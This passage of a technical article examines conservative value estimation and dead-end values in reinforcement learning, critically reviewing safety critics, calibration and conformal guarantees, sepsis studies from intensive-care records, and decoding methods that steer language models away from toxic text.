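The subtraction is largest for actions with little data. With α = 0.05 and μ uniform over 25 treatments, a treatment that doctors gave to 20% of similar patients loses 0.01. One given to 4% loses 0.05, and one given to 0.2% loses 1, which forbids it entirely. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α puts every action's learned value at or below its true value under the policy being evaluated, provided μ includes only actions in the data. The basic penalty therefore suits the security cap, which applies to each action separately.

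Their preferred version is less conservative. It adds back α times the average value of the recorded actions, so the amount subtracted becomes α[μ(a)/b(a) − 1]. The value of the treatment given to 20% of patients now rises by 0.04 instead of falling by 0.01. The policy's average learned value still can't exceed its true value, but the learned values of individual actions can exceed theirs, so this version does not guarantee security.

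To test the bounds, Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns for a simulated hopping robot. The table gives the prediction minus the actual return, in units of task reward. The last column is for a common alternative, which takes the lowest prediction from 20 networks.

| Training data | Basic penalty | Preferred version | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −151 | −43 | +24,050 |
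| Mixed | −23 | −11 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −157 | −7 | +885,000 |

Both penalties kept the average prediction below the true value, while even the lowest prediction from 20 networks was far too high. These averages over many states don't show that the basic penalty bounded each action's value. Kumar and colleagues also leave a full theory for deep networks to future work.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, apply the preferred version to a safety critic. Their critic Q_C predicts a positive probability of failure, so the signs are reversed and the penalty pushes the prediction up. Before each step, the agent samples actions from its policy until it finds one with a predicted risk at or below

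ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the failure rate that the designer will accept. After 100 unsuccessful samples, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. With their γ of 0.99 and a χ of 0.03, ε is at most 0.0003. If recent failures exceed χ, ε is negative and no probability can pass, so the agent always falls back on the lowest risk it can find.

They also prove a bound on the new policy's failure probability after each update, which holds with high probability:

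P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the extra risk of the policy's actions, and δ limits how far the policy can change in one update. ε_C is the largest average extra risk of the new policy in any state, for which the paper can guarantee only a limit of 2.

With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term can be as large as 2,800. Cancelling it would require a Δ of 28, which is impossible because the critic's output can't exceed 1. Even an ε_C of 0.01 would make the term 14. The bound is therefore too loose to limit a probability in these experiments.

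The evidence for the method is experimental. On five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps and walking on four legs, the agent had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. It still failed quite often early in training, even with χ = 0, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to errors in the untrained critic. Failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Performance was nearly the same for penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although in the theory this strength determines how much error the critic can absorb.

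### Checking a critic against real outcomes

Another approach is to measure and correct the critic's errors. A critic is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the cases with a predicted risk of 10% end in failure. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tested safety predictors for a simulated racing car and two other systems controlled from images. The raw predictions were often overconfident, and recalibrating them consistently reduced the error, even for predictions far into the future.

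But calibration is measured over groups of actions, while the security condition applies to each action separately. If one step in ten is fatal and the rest are harmless, a critic that assigns every step a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated, yet the resulting cap lets the agent take the fatal step up to 90% of the time.

Conformal prediction provides a margin with a stated error rate. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to set a threshold for a robot that must avoid spills. Suppose the designer ranks 99 recorded action sequences that caused spills by the model's predicted probability of failure. If the robot rejects every sequence whose predicted probability is equal to or above the fifth lowest, it will accept a new spill-causing sequence with probability at most 5%. This holds if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones,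 which roughly means that it comes from the same source. The method needs at least 19 recorded failures for a 5% guarantee.

The choice of calibration data determines which mistake the guarantee limits. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) both calibrate on successful runs, which limits how often the system interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but not how often it misses a failure.

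A designer can also test the whole controller without measuring the accuracy of its values. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) derives a failure bound of (k + 1)/(N + 1) from k failures in N test runs. With no failures in 99 runs, the bound is 1%. However, this figure is an average over all the test sets the designer might have drawn, and a particular set may produce unusually few failures. A controller that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 99 runs.

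These guarantees can fail when conditions change after testing. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore adjusts the margin while the robot is running. At each step, the method compares the predicted safety value of the last action with a new estimate based on the state that followed. It sets the margin based on past overestimates, subtracts it from the next prediction, and switches to a backup policy if the result is too low. In the long run, the predictions exceed the new estimates by more than the margin on at most a chosen fraction α of steps.

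This guarantee concerns agreement between successive learned values, not actual failures, as Huriot and colleagues acknowledge by calling it "soft". The same check on dead-end values could miss a serious error. If a critic wrongly assigned a value of 0 to every state in a fall, each prediction would match the next, and the check would detect no problem until the agent hit the ground.

*Certify, Then Select* (2026) does not rely on the critic for safety. Its system predicts the robot's path and the movement of hazards over a short sequence of actions, and certifies the sequence only if the path stays safe after allowing for prediction errors. The critic then chooses among the certified sequences, so it can be arbitrarily wrong without making a certified step unsafe. The designer instead needs reliable limits on the motion-prediction errors, which are easier to check than the critic's errors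 because the robot observes the actual motion moments later.

### False alarms and lost reward

Pessimism makes an agent avoid actions that are safe. If the values for running, walking and waiting are all too low by 0.25, the caps fall from 0.3, 0.675 and 0.75 to 0.05, 0.425 and 0.5. They now add up to 0.975, which is less than 1, so no policy can respect them, although the true risks haven't changed. In a system that only raises warnings, the same error causes false alarms. Fatemi and colleagues note that deep Q-learning's usual optimism leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dead ends.

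The lost reward can be large. Huriot and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps while avoiding obstacles:

| Controller | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive margin, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive margin, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

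Most of the loss in reward came from adding a safety filter at all. Replacing its fixed threshold with an adaptive margin greatly reduced unsafe steps and lowered reward only slightly more. With α = 0.4, the car even reached slightly more goals. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also found that a stricter limit on failures made task reward grow more slowly.

More accurate values would reduce this drawback. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues that critics often sacrifice performance unnecessarily when they don't track the true probability of safety. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce excess pessimism by learning from several recorded steps at a time instead of one. This moves the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the data. Their method consistently outperformed single-step methods on a standard set of benchmarks.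 Learning from several steps would suit dead-end values, because the exact value of the recorded policy can never be above Q_D*. Longer sequences would also carry the −1 from a failure back to earlier actions through fewer of the maximum operations that make danger look smaller.

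## What did the method find in intensive-care records?

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is common in intensive care, and its treatment can also harm patients. In 2021 Fatemi and colleagues used dead-end values to look for septic patients whom no treatment could have saved, and for treatments that made reaching that point more likely. They had only past records, so they could flag treatments that looked dangerous but couldn't test whether avoiding them would have saved anyone.

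### One hospital and three networks

The records came from one Boston hospital and covered 2001 to 2012. The researchers selected 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 44 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The treatment at each step was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

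A patient counted as a death only if they died within 48 hours of the last observation, so someone who died a week later counted as a survivor. The failure state was the last entry in the record of a patient who died. It could come hours or days before death, for example when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment.

A single set of measurements doesn't show whether a patient is getting better or worse, so the first of three neural networks condensed all the measurements and treatments so far into 64 numbers, which served as the state. It learned to do this by predicting the patient's next measurements. From the state, the second network estimated Q_D for each of the 25 treatments, and the third estimated the rescue value Q_R. Both learned with Double DQN. The researchers trained the networks on 75% of the patients, used 5% for validation and tested on the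 remaining 20%, which included 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

Only the last step of a fatal stay carries the reward of −1, so these steps made up a tiny part of the data. To compensate, each training batch of 64 steps contained 62 drawn from all the training records and 2 drawn only from the last steps of fatal stays.

The researchers gave a treatment a red flag if its Q_D was below −0.25 and its Q_R was below 0.75. To flag a patient's state, they applied the same thresholds to the median values of the 25 treatments. They also defined a yellow flag, with thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85, as an earlier warning. They chose the thresholds from histograms comparing test patients who survived with those who died, so the error rates may be higher on new patients than the published rates.

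### How many deaths the flags anticipated

The table shows how often red flags appeared as the end of the stay approached.

| Hours before the end | Treatments flagged: patients who died | Treatments flagged: survivors | States flagged: patients who died | States flagged: survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
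| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Fatemi and colleagues concluded that more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before death were harmful, and that 2.7% of these patients were already in a dead end 48 hours before death. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag that lasted eight hours or more, compared with 0.5% of survivors. But 89.3% of those who died had no flag in their first eight hours, which suggests that they were not beyond help when their records began.

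Red flags were much more common among patients who died, but they missed most deaths. Even four hours before the end, only 22% of dying patients had a red flag on their state. Another 17.6% had a yellow flag, and about 60% had neither.

The figures for the earliest warnings are based on very few patients. The 48-hour figures could include only patients with long enough stays, and the published percentages fit 5 patients out of 185. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. In the first version of the paper, which used 47 variables instead of 44, the figure was 3.8%, or about 7 patients. The share of treatments flagged at 24 hours was more stable, at 11% in the first version and 12% in the second.

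A low false-positive rate can also be misleading when far more patients survive than die. At 24 hours, the 12.2% is consistent with 30 of 246 patients who died. If nearly all the 2,660 survivors had stays that long, 0.6% of them would be about 16 people, so about a third of the flagged treatments would have gone to patients who lived.

### Why a red flag doesn't mark a dead end

In theory, every action in a dead end has a Q_D* of exactly −1. A value of −0.25 means that the patient would die 25% of the time under the best possible care, so most patients with that value could be saved. The results fit the view that flagged patients could often be saved better than the claim that their deaths were unavoidable. At 48 hours, about five dying patients and 0.2% of survivors were in red-flagged states. That 0.2% could be another five people, none of whom was in a dead end.

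Using the median guards against overestimates, but it moves the flag still further from the definition of a dead end because it measures the typical treatment rather than the best one. A state is a dead end only if its best treatment has a value of −1. If 13 treatments had a value of −0.3 and the other 12 were perfectly safe, the median would be −0.3 and the state could receive a red flag, even though a doctor could avoid all the risk by choosing one of the 12 safe treatments.

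The extra deaths in each training batch also distort the values. If stays averaged 12 steps, the last step of a fatal stay was about five times as likely to enter a batch as any other step. Suppose a treatment kills one patient in 16 immediately and the other 15 recover. Counting the death five times gives 5 deaths and 15 recoveries, so the learned risk is 25% instead of about 6%. In this example, a treatment at the red threshold would have only a quarter of the risk its value indicates.

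This error makes treatments look more dangerous, whereas the optimistic bias of deep Q-learning makes them look safer. The two may partly cancel out, but the published results don't show which is larger. The researchers could have compared predicted risks with death rates, but this would have been an imperfect test because Q_D* assumes the best possible care and the patients received ordinary care.

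Fatemi and colleagues warn that red flags "should not be interpreted as mathematical dead-ends with full precision". A flag may still help show that a patient needs attention, since flags were far more common before a death. But thresholds this far above −1 don't establish the study's stronger claim that it confirmed the existence of dead ends.

### Did the flagged treatments do harm?

To study what happened around a warning, the researchers aligned patients' records at the first flag, red or yellow. They included 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, all with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it. On average, the two groups had similar values before the flag, and these began to fall 4 to 8 hours before it. After the flag, the values rose slightly in both groups, then collapsed in the patients who died and kept improving in the survivors.

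Some of this pattern arises because the researchers aligned the data at each patient's first flag. That flag marks the first time the patient's values fall below the threshold, so even values that fluctuated at random would fall just before it and tend to recover just after. The later difference between the groups is better evidence that the values reflect something real about the patients, because the alignment doesn't produce it.

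The downturn coincided with a sharp increase in fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead ends, since the change came before the flag. But doctors also give stronger treatment to patients who are getting worse, and a learner without all the information the doctors had will attribute the decline to the treatment. The four-hour steps make the order of events harder to establish, because each step combines all the measurements and doses from that period.

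The paper's introduction also describes the values as detecting deterioration 4 to 8 hours before clinical interventions. In the results, however, the values fall at the same time as treatment increases. Both changes come before the flag, so a doctor who had just raised the dose would already know that the patient was deteriorating.

The researchers respond to the objection about sicker patients by noting that the two groups had similar values and similar SOFA scores (a standard measure of organ failure) before the downturn. They say this "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different". The similarity does make a large difference in recorded severity less likely, but the groups could still have differed in ways that the score doesn't measure, such as an underlying cancer or a patient's wish to avoid aggressive treatment.

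They also found that the treatments patients received had lower values than the fifth-best of the 25 available, and concluded that better treatments had been available. Errors in the values alone could produce this gap. In the earlier example, 25 treatments all have a true value of −0.5, but their learned values contain random errors. The fifth-highest learned value would average about −0.41, while the learned value of a treatment chosen without regard to these errors would average −0.5.

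The individual cases raise a different problem. One patient's values dropped suddenly between the fifth and sixth steps, a few hours before the presumed onset of sepsis. But according to the nurses' notes, doctors had already put the patient on a ventilator during the fourth step. By the sixth, the patient had low blood pressure and was receiving vasopressin. The staff were waiting for a relative before deciding whether to switch to comfort care. In the two other cases in the appendix, care also moved from trying to save the patient towards comfort.

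Fatemi and colleagues regard such notes as confirmation that dead ends exist. However, a decision to stop treatment makes death nearly certain even if further treatment might have worked. A program that learns from these records can't distinguish a patient whom nobody could save from one whom doctors and family had decided to stop treating. If a hospital then used the program's flags to decide when to stop treatment, those decisions would add deaths to the records and seem to confirm the flags.

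The researchers say that nobody should use the method as the only reason to deny a patient treatment. They intended the flags to draw a doctor's attention to a risk and to narrow the choice of treatments. They also acknowledge that they did not test the flags on another hospital's patients, ask clinicians to review the treatments the program advised against, or check whether the results differed between demographic groups.

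The researchers also didn't compare the flags with those of an ordinary program trained to predict death. They argue that such a program would lack the formal link to the lowest achievable risk. The exact values do have that link, but an ordinary program also predicts deaths, so the learned values' success at predicting them can't show that they measure what treatment could have achieved.

### Looking at the worst outcomes

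Two years later, Killian and colleagues tried to give earlier warnings. Their networks predict a distribution of possible returns for each treatment instead of a single average. The program draws 1,000 samples from the distribution and averages the worst fraction α of them, so with α = 0.1 it averages the worst 100. They added Kumar and colleagues' conservative penalty during training, which lowers the values of treatments that the data don't support.

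A second study used data from 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died, and recorded their condition every hour instead of every four hours. The patients came from the same Boston hospital, between 2008 and 2019, so the study was not an external validation of the first. A different kind of network, designed for irregular measurements, produced the states. The test set contained 1,070 survivors and 167 patients who died.

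To compare the methods, the researchers varied the thresholds and counted how many survivors and how many patients who died ever received a flag. They summarised the results with the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as more endangered than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

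| | Single average value | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No conservative penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Each change alone brought most of the improvement, and adding the second brought little more. A hospital could therefore have kept the original method's simpler values and gained most of the benefit from the penalty alone. (The study describes the figures for distributions in one place as averages over many settings of α and in another as the best setting.)

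The penalty had to be mild. The main experiment used a weight of 0.035, and with weights above 0.2 the new method did worse than the original at every setting of α. This fits the earlier point that a pessimistic estimate can protect an agent but also make its options harder to tell apart.

The comparison also favoured the new method in how training settings were chosen. Killian and colleagues ran 100 trials to find good settings for it, but for the original method they appear to have used the 2021 settings, which came from a different set of patients. The new method's advantage also varied with the amount of data. Its AUC fell from 0.791 with all the training patients to 0.702 with 75% of them, while the original method's fell only from 0.663 to 0.644, so the gap more than halved. With 10% of the patients, the gap was wider than with the full data, at 0.685 against 0.535. Since the new method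 did about equally well with 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, the jump at 100% may be partly due to chance or the choice of settings.

### Earlier warnings and more false alarms

The new method gave its first warning about 10 hours earlier on average. But the warnings came earlier for survivors as well as for patients who died, as would happen if the program had simply become easier to alarm. The study's count of patients who never received a flag makes it possible to calculate what a warning meant:

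| Method | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 11% | 37% |
| New, α = 1 | 58% | 16% | 36% |
| New, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% | 26% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% | 17% |
| New, α = 0.05 | 95% | 80% | 16% |

A program that flagged every patient would score 13.5% in the last column, which is the death rate in the test set. With α = 0.1, the new method missed few deaths, but the patients it flagged were only slightly more likely to die than the average patient in the study. The clearest improvement in the table is with α = 1, where the new method found many more deaths than the original and its flags were about as reliable.

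A fair test of which method warns earlier would set both to flag the same share of survivors and then compare the times of their first warnings. Killian and colleagues compared the AUCs over the whole range of thresholds but compared warning times only at fixed thresholds. They present the choice of α as an advantage because it lets a hospital decide how many false alarms to accept in return for earlier warnings, but the original method's thresholds offer a similar choice.

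### What a worst-case average can add

Looking at the worst outcomes seems as though it should reveal dangers that an ordinary average hides. For exact dead-end values it cannot, because the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes depends only on α and the probability of death, p. As in the earlier calculation of worst-case caps,

worst-case average = −min(1, p/α)

With α = 0.1, the two measures compare as follows:

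| Probability of death, p | Ordinary value | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −1 |
| 40% | −0.40 | −1 |

The worst-case average never ranks a safer treatment below a more dangerous one. It stretches the scale for small risks and treats all risks of α or more as equal. A threshold of −0.5 on the average of the worst tenth flags the same treatments as a threshold of −0.05 on the ordinary value. The same holds for the median over 25 treatments and for the rescue value, if every stay ends in death or recovery. With exact values, the worst-case average can't improve the AUC and could lower it by giving a 10% risk the same score as a 40% risk.

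The improvement must therefore come mainly from better estimates. The results with α = 1 support this, because at that setting the new method averages all outcomes, which gives the ordinary value. Its threshold was then −0.5, which corresponds to a 50% risk of death, while the original method's was −0.15, or a 15% risk. If both methods' values had been accurate, the new method would have flagged fewer patients. It flagged more, both among those who died and among survivors, so at least one method's values must have been far from the true probabilities.

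Learning a distribution may help because the network gets a more detailed training signal, and the penalty counteracts Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. A learned distribution can also contain values between −1 and 0, which exact returns never take. The worst-case average can then change the order of two treatments, but only because of errors in the distribution.

Killian and colleagues also tested their method on LifeGate, the grid world with a hidden area of dead ends. They trained both methods on a million random moves, then ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent followed one of two routes designed to pass through the dead-end area. With α = 0.1, their method raised the alarm three steps earlier on average.

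The thresholds, −0.15 for the original method and −0.5 for the new one, also explain part of this difference. If both methods had learned the exact values, the original would have raised the alarm at a 15% risk and the new one at a 5% risk, so the new one should still have raised it first.

Still, the original's threshold doesn't fully explain its poor performance. In an ordinary cell right next to the dead-end area, every action carries at least a 40% risk, so accurate values would have triggered the alarm there. But the original often gave no warning until the agent was well inside the area. Its learned values must have been too optimistic. This is again an estimation error, which a better-trained network could correct without using a worst-case average.

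### Uneven time steps and later medical work

Hospital staff don't make decisions exactly every four hours, and outpatients may go months between visits. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted Q-learning to such gaps. If k units of time pass between two decisions, the update uses this target:

target = ρ + γᵏ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Here ρ is the discounted reward collected during the gap. An ordinary update would discount the next value by γ whether the gap lasted a day or three months.

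The correction makes no difference for dead-end values. With γ = 1, γᵏ is also 1, and ρ is −1 if the patient died during the gap and 0 otherwise, so the target is the same as before. A designer can therefore learn dead-end values from irregular decisions without dividing the records into equal steps. The state still has to contain enough information about the past, including the time since the last measurement if that affects the risk.

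The paper tested the method on doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and did not study dead ends. The data covered 28,444 patients whose visits were between one day and three months apart, and the goal was to keep a measure of clotting within a target range. When the researchers filled the gaps between visits with artificial daily steps, most of the recorded decisions became "maintain the current dose", and the learned policy mostly did the same. The version that allowed for uneven gaps made more varied choices, closer to those of the doctors.

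One of its results does bear on the sepsis study. Double DQN, which the 2021 study had used, overestimated values by nearly ten times as much as a method that considers only treatments likely to appear in the data. Fatemi and colleagues had already suggested replacing Double DQN with a method designed for fixed records, and the warfarin result suggests the change could make a large difference.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) has since studied the length of the steps. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024) uses temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, to predict deaths directly.

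*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) gives a reason to account for the risk of death even when treatment has another goal. It used the records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train policies for giving sedatives and painkillers. A policy trained only to reduce pain recommended actions associated with more deaths, counted up to 30 days after discharge. A policy trained to both reduce pain and improve survival was associated with fewer. These are associations in past records, so hidden causes could explain them, as with the sepsis results. The study also combined the two goals in one policy instead of learning a separate dead-end value.

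None of these results shows that a doctor who followed the flags would save more patients. According to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, researchers have used most such models to generate hypotheses, and bedside use is still a long way off. Killian and colleagues described their method as a proof of concept and wrote in 2023 that they were beginning to apply it to healthcare problems with clinicians.

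## Can the same values steer a language model's choice of words?

Researchers can test dead-end values more safely on a language model than on patients, because the model can write thousands of bad sentences without hurting anyone. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program uses these probabilities to pick the next token. *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called rectification, which uses dead-end values to limit the probability of tokens that tend to lead to toxic text, meaning text that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

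### Writing as a decision process

The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. A finished text that a classifier labels toxic is a failure state. As before, the reward is −1 for reaching a failure state and 0 otherwise, with no discount.

Text generation suits the theory better than hospital treatment does. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the transitions are known and deterministic. The state contains the whole history of the text, so no hidden cause can influence both the choice of token and the outcome. Every text ends within a limited number of tokens, which rules out the endless loops that gave the undiscounted equation false solutions.

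True dead ends are rare, however, because later words can redeem almost any opening. An insult may turn out to be a quotation that the next clause condemns. Cao and colleagues therefore define a β-dead-end, a text that will end up toxic with probability at least β, and soften the security condition to match:

if P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) ≥ λ, then π(s,a) ≤ 1 − βλ

Here P_D and F_D are the probabilities of reaching a β-dead-end and of reaching an ending that is toxic with probability above β. Appending a token is deterministic, so their sum is either 0 or 1. A token that leads to a β-dead-end may have a probability of at most 1 − β, and the condition doesn't restrict other tokens.

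The paper proves that the usual cap, 1 + Q_D*, satisfies the security condition, but the proof depends on what β includes. Q_D* is the value under the best possible continuation. With a yes-or-no classifier, it is −1 when every continuation is toxic and 0 when even one is harmless. Since a harmless continuation almost always exists, nearly every cap would be 1 and the method would have almost no effect. The paper also includes the randomness of the model's sampling in β, but Q_D* doesn't account for it. Suppose a model turns an opening into toxic text 80% of the time, although a polite ending exists. The condition with β = 0.8 would limit the probability of the token that led there to 0.2, but the cap from Q_D* would be 1.

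### Training the small model

The method works in practice because it learns a different value. Ordinary Q-learning would take the maximum over about 50,000 possible next tokens, nearly all of them untried and valued close to 0. Cao and colleagues instead used an update known as SARSA, whose target uses the token a′ that actually came next in the data:

target = r + Q_D(s′,a′), with Q_D(s′,a′) clipped to the range from −1 to 0

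This update learns Q^π, the value of the policy that produced the data. As explained earlier, an exact Q^π gives a valid cap. It is also more useful here because it measures how often a model writing in its usual way goes on to produce toxic text.

The researchers took the first 11 tokens of comments from a news-comment platform and had a language model write ten continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. A classifier with 96.1% accuracy on held-out comments scored the continuations for toxicity. The researchers kept only the most and least toxic of each ten, which gave them 312,000 training texts. The value network was the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters.

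Keeping only the most and least toxic continuations distorts the probabilities. If 10% of an opening's continuations are toxic, the most toxic of ten will be toxic 65% of the time and the least toxic almost never, so about 33% of the training texts for that opening are toxic. If 90% of the continuations are toxic, about 67% of the training texts are. The learned values therefore overstate the danger of mild openings and understate that of the worst ones.

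While the large model writes, the program limits each token's probability to

cap = (1 + Q_D − ε) / (1 − ε), or 0 if this is negative

The designer chooses ε. A token with a risk of 0.5 has a cap of 0.5 when ε = 0 and 0.29 when ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3, any token with a risk above 0.7 is removed. The program needs only the large model's token probabilities, so one value network can steer any model with the same vocabulary. Even these probabilities can be hard to get. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 normally returned five per step, and the researchers needed special permission to see 100.

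### Results on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these tests. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and Google's Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
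|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| Banned-word list | 76.8% | 27.0% |
| Further training on filtered text | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Self-Debiasing | 58.7% | 11.5% |
| Test-time filter | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4, with test-time filter | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Self-Debiasing finds the tokens that become more likely when a model is told to be offensive, and lowers their probability. The test-time filter has the model write up to four continuations and keeps the first one that a classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. The filter did slightly better than rectification on non-toxic prompts, so rectification had a clear advantage only on toxic ones. Combining the two worked best on both kinds of prompt.

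On a harder set of 1,225 prompts, with one continuation each, rectification with ε = 0.3 reduced the share of toxic continuations from 61.1% to 10.1% for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). For GPT-3 (175 billion), the share fell from 53.8% to 4.9%, although the value network was trained only on text from GPT-2 XL. With the test-time filter, about 17% of continuations were toxic for both models.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 17.5 without rectification, 17.6 with rectification at ε = 0.1, and 21.6 at ε = 0.3. Human judges also compared rectified text with text from Self-Debiasing on 150 prompts. They rated the rectified text less toxic in 26.6% of cases and more toxic in 15.3%, and found no real difference in grammar or coherence.

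The method can avoid only the failures its classifier detects. With ε = 0, rectification cut GPT-3's overall toxicity by 61% but lowered its rate of threats only from 16.2% to 15.3%. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because only 0.3% of the classifier's training comments were threats.

In another test, GPT-2 XL wrote the first few words of a reply before the caps were applied. For a prompt about a shouting taxi driver, GPT-2 XL alone wrote a death threat with a toxicity score of 96%. With caps from the start, the score was 3%. With caps only after "I'm going to", it was 5%, and after "I'm going to kill" it was 44%, because the next word became "something". A harmless ending was still possible at that point, but harder to reach.

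### When the cap doesn't bind

The cap limits each action separately, as it does with the 25 hospital treatments, so with 50,000 tokens to choose from, it matters only where the model concentrates its probability. With ε = 0, the cap would reduce the probability of an insult with a risk of 0.8 from 0.6 to 0.2, but it would not affect ten insults that each have a probability of 0.03 and a risk of 0.9.

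With ε = 0.3, all ten insults disappear, so most of the protection against unlikely tokens comes from ε rather than from the security condition. The designer has to set ε, and if it is too high, there may be no tokens left to choose from. The plain cap (ε = 0) is more useful when a program always follows the most probable tokens, as in the test on harder prompts, where the cap by itself halved GPT-2 XL's toxic share, to 30.8%.

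### Decoding methods since 2023

Many newer methods shift all the probabilities instead of capping them. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, SASA, which works without a value network. It uses a linear boundary fitted between the model's hidden states for toxic and harmless comments. A hidden state is the list of numbers with which the model represents the text so far. For each candidate token, SASA measures how far the extended text would lie from the boundary, and on which side, and adjusts the token's score accordingly.

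In one example, a hostile prompt ends with "I wish you", and SASA lowers the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003. A cap with ε = 0 would not change that probability unless the estimated risk of "die" exceeded 97%. However, SASA needs access to the model's hidden states, and its classifier learns to judge the text so far rather than predict how it will end.

Ko and colleagues compared methods on GPT2-Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts. RAD, a rival method, adjusts likely tokens with a separate reward model.

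| Method | Average highest toxicity score in 25 tries | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large alone | 0.327 | 19.1% | 6.6 |
| Rectification | 0.180 | 1.4% | 25.1 |
| RAD | 0.114 | 1.2% | 10.1 |
| SASA | 0.083 | 0.8% | 12.1 |

SASA and RAD produced less toxic and more fluent text than rectification, but the comparison isn't even because Ko and colleagues ran the first two methods themselves and copied rectification's figures from an earlier paper. They warn that Perspective's scoring changes over time. Among harder prompts, SASA reduced the share with a toxic continuation from 97.4% to 44.7% for Llama-2 7B, and from 89.2% to 17.1% for the newer Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

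A method can also correct text after the model has written it. *From Chaos to Cure* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-billion-parameter model to replace toxic phrases in the prompt and then revise the large model's answer to match. This needs neither token probabilities nor a shared vocabulary. It reduced the share of randomly chosen prompts that GPT-2 XL continued with toxic text from 58.4% to 7.1%, and the text became more fluent. The paper does not compare this method with rectification. *BarrierSteer* (2026) instead changes the model's hidden state when that state crosses a learned safety boundary, without predicting the rest of the text.

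Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) describe the closest successor to rectification, a token filter, in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They train a small network on the model's hidden states to predict V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues as usual. In the notation of dead-end values, V = 1 + Q^π. The filter forbids every token whose V is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

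With exact values, this threshold limits the risk of the whole text, which a threshold on Q_D* does not. Removing the most dangerous tokens at each step can only raise the average safety of the rest, so the filtered model is at least as safe as V predicts, and every text it can reach has a probability of at least c of ending safely. The filter also can't run out of tokens partway through, because V is the average of the next tokens' values. If V is at least c, at least one next token must also reach c. In practice, the program draws a limited number of candidates, and if none of them reaches c, it takes the safest one.

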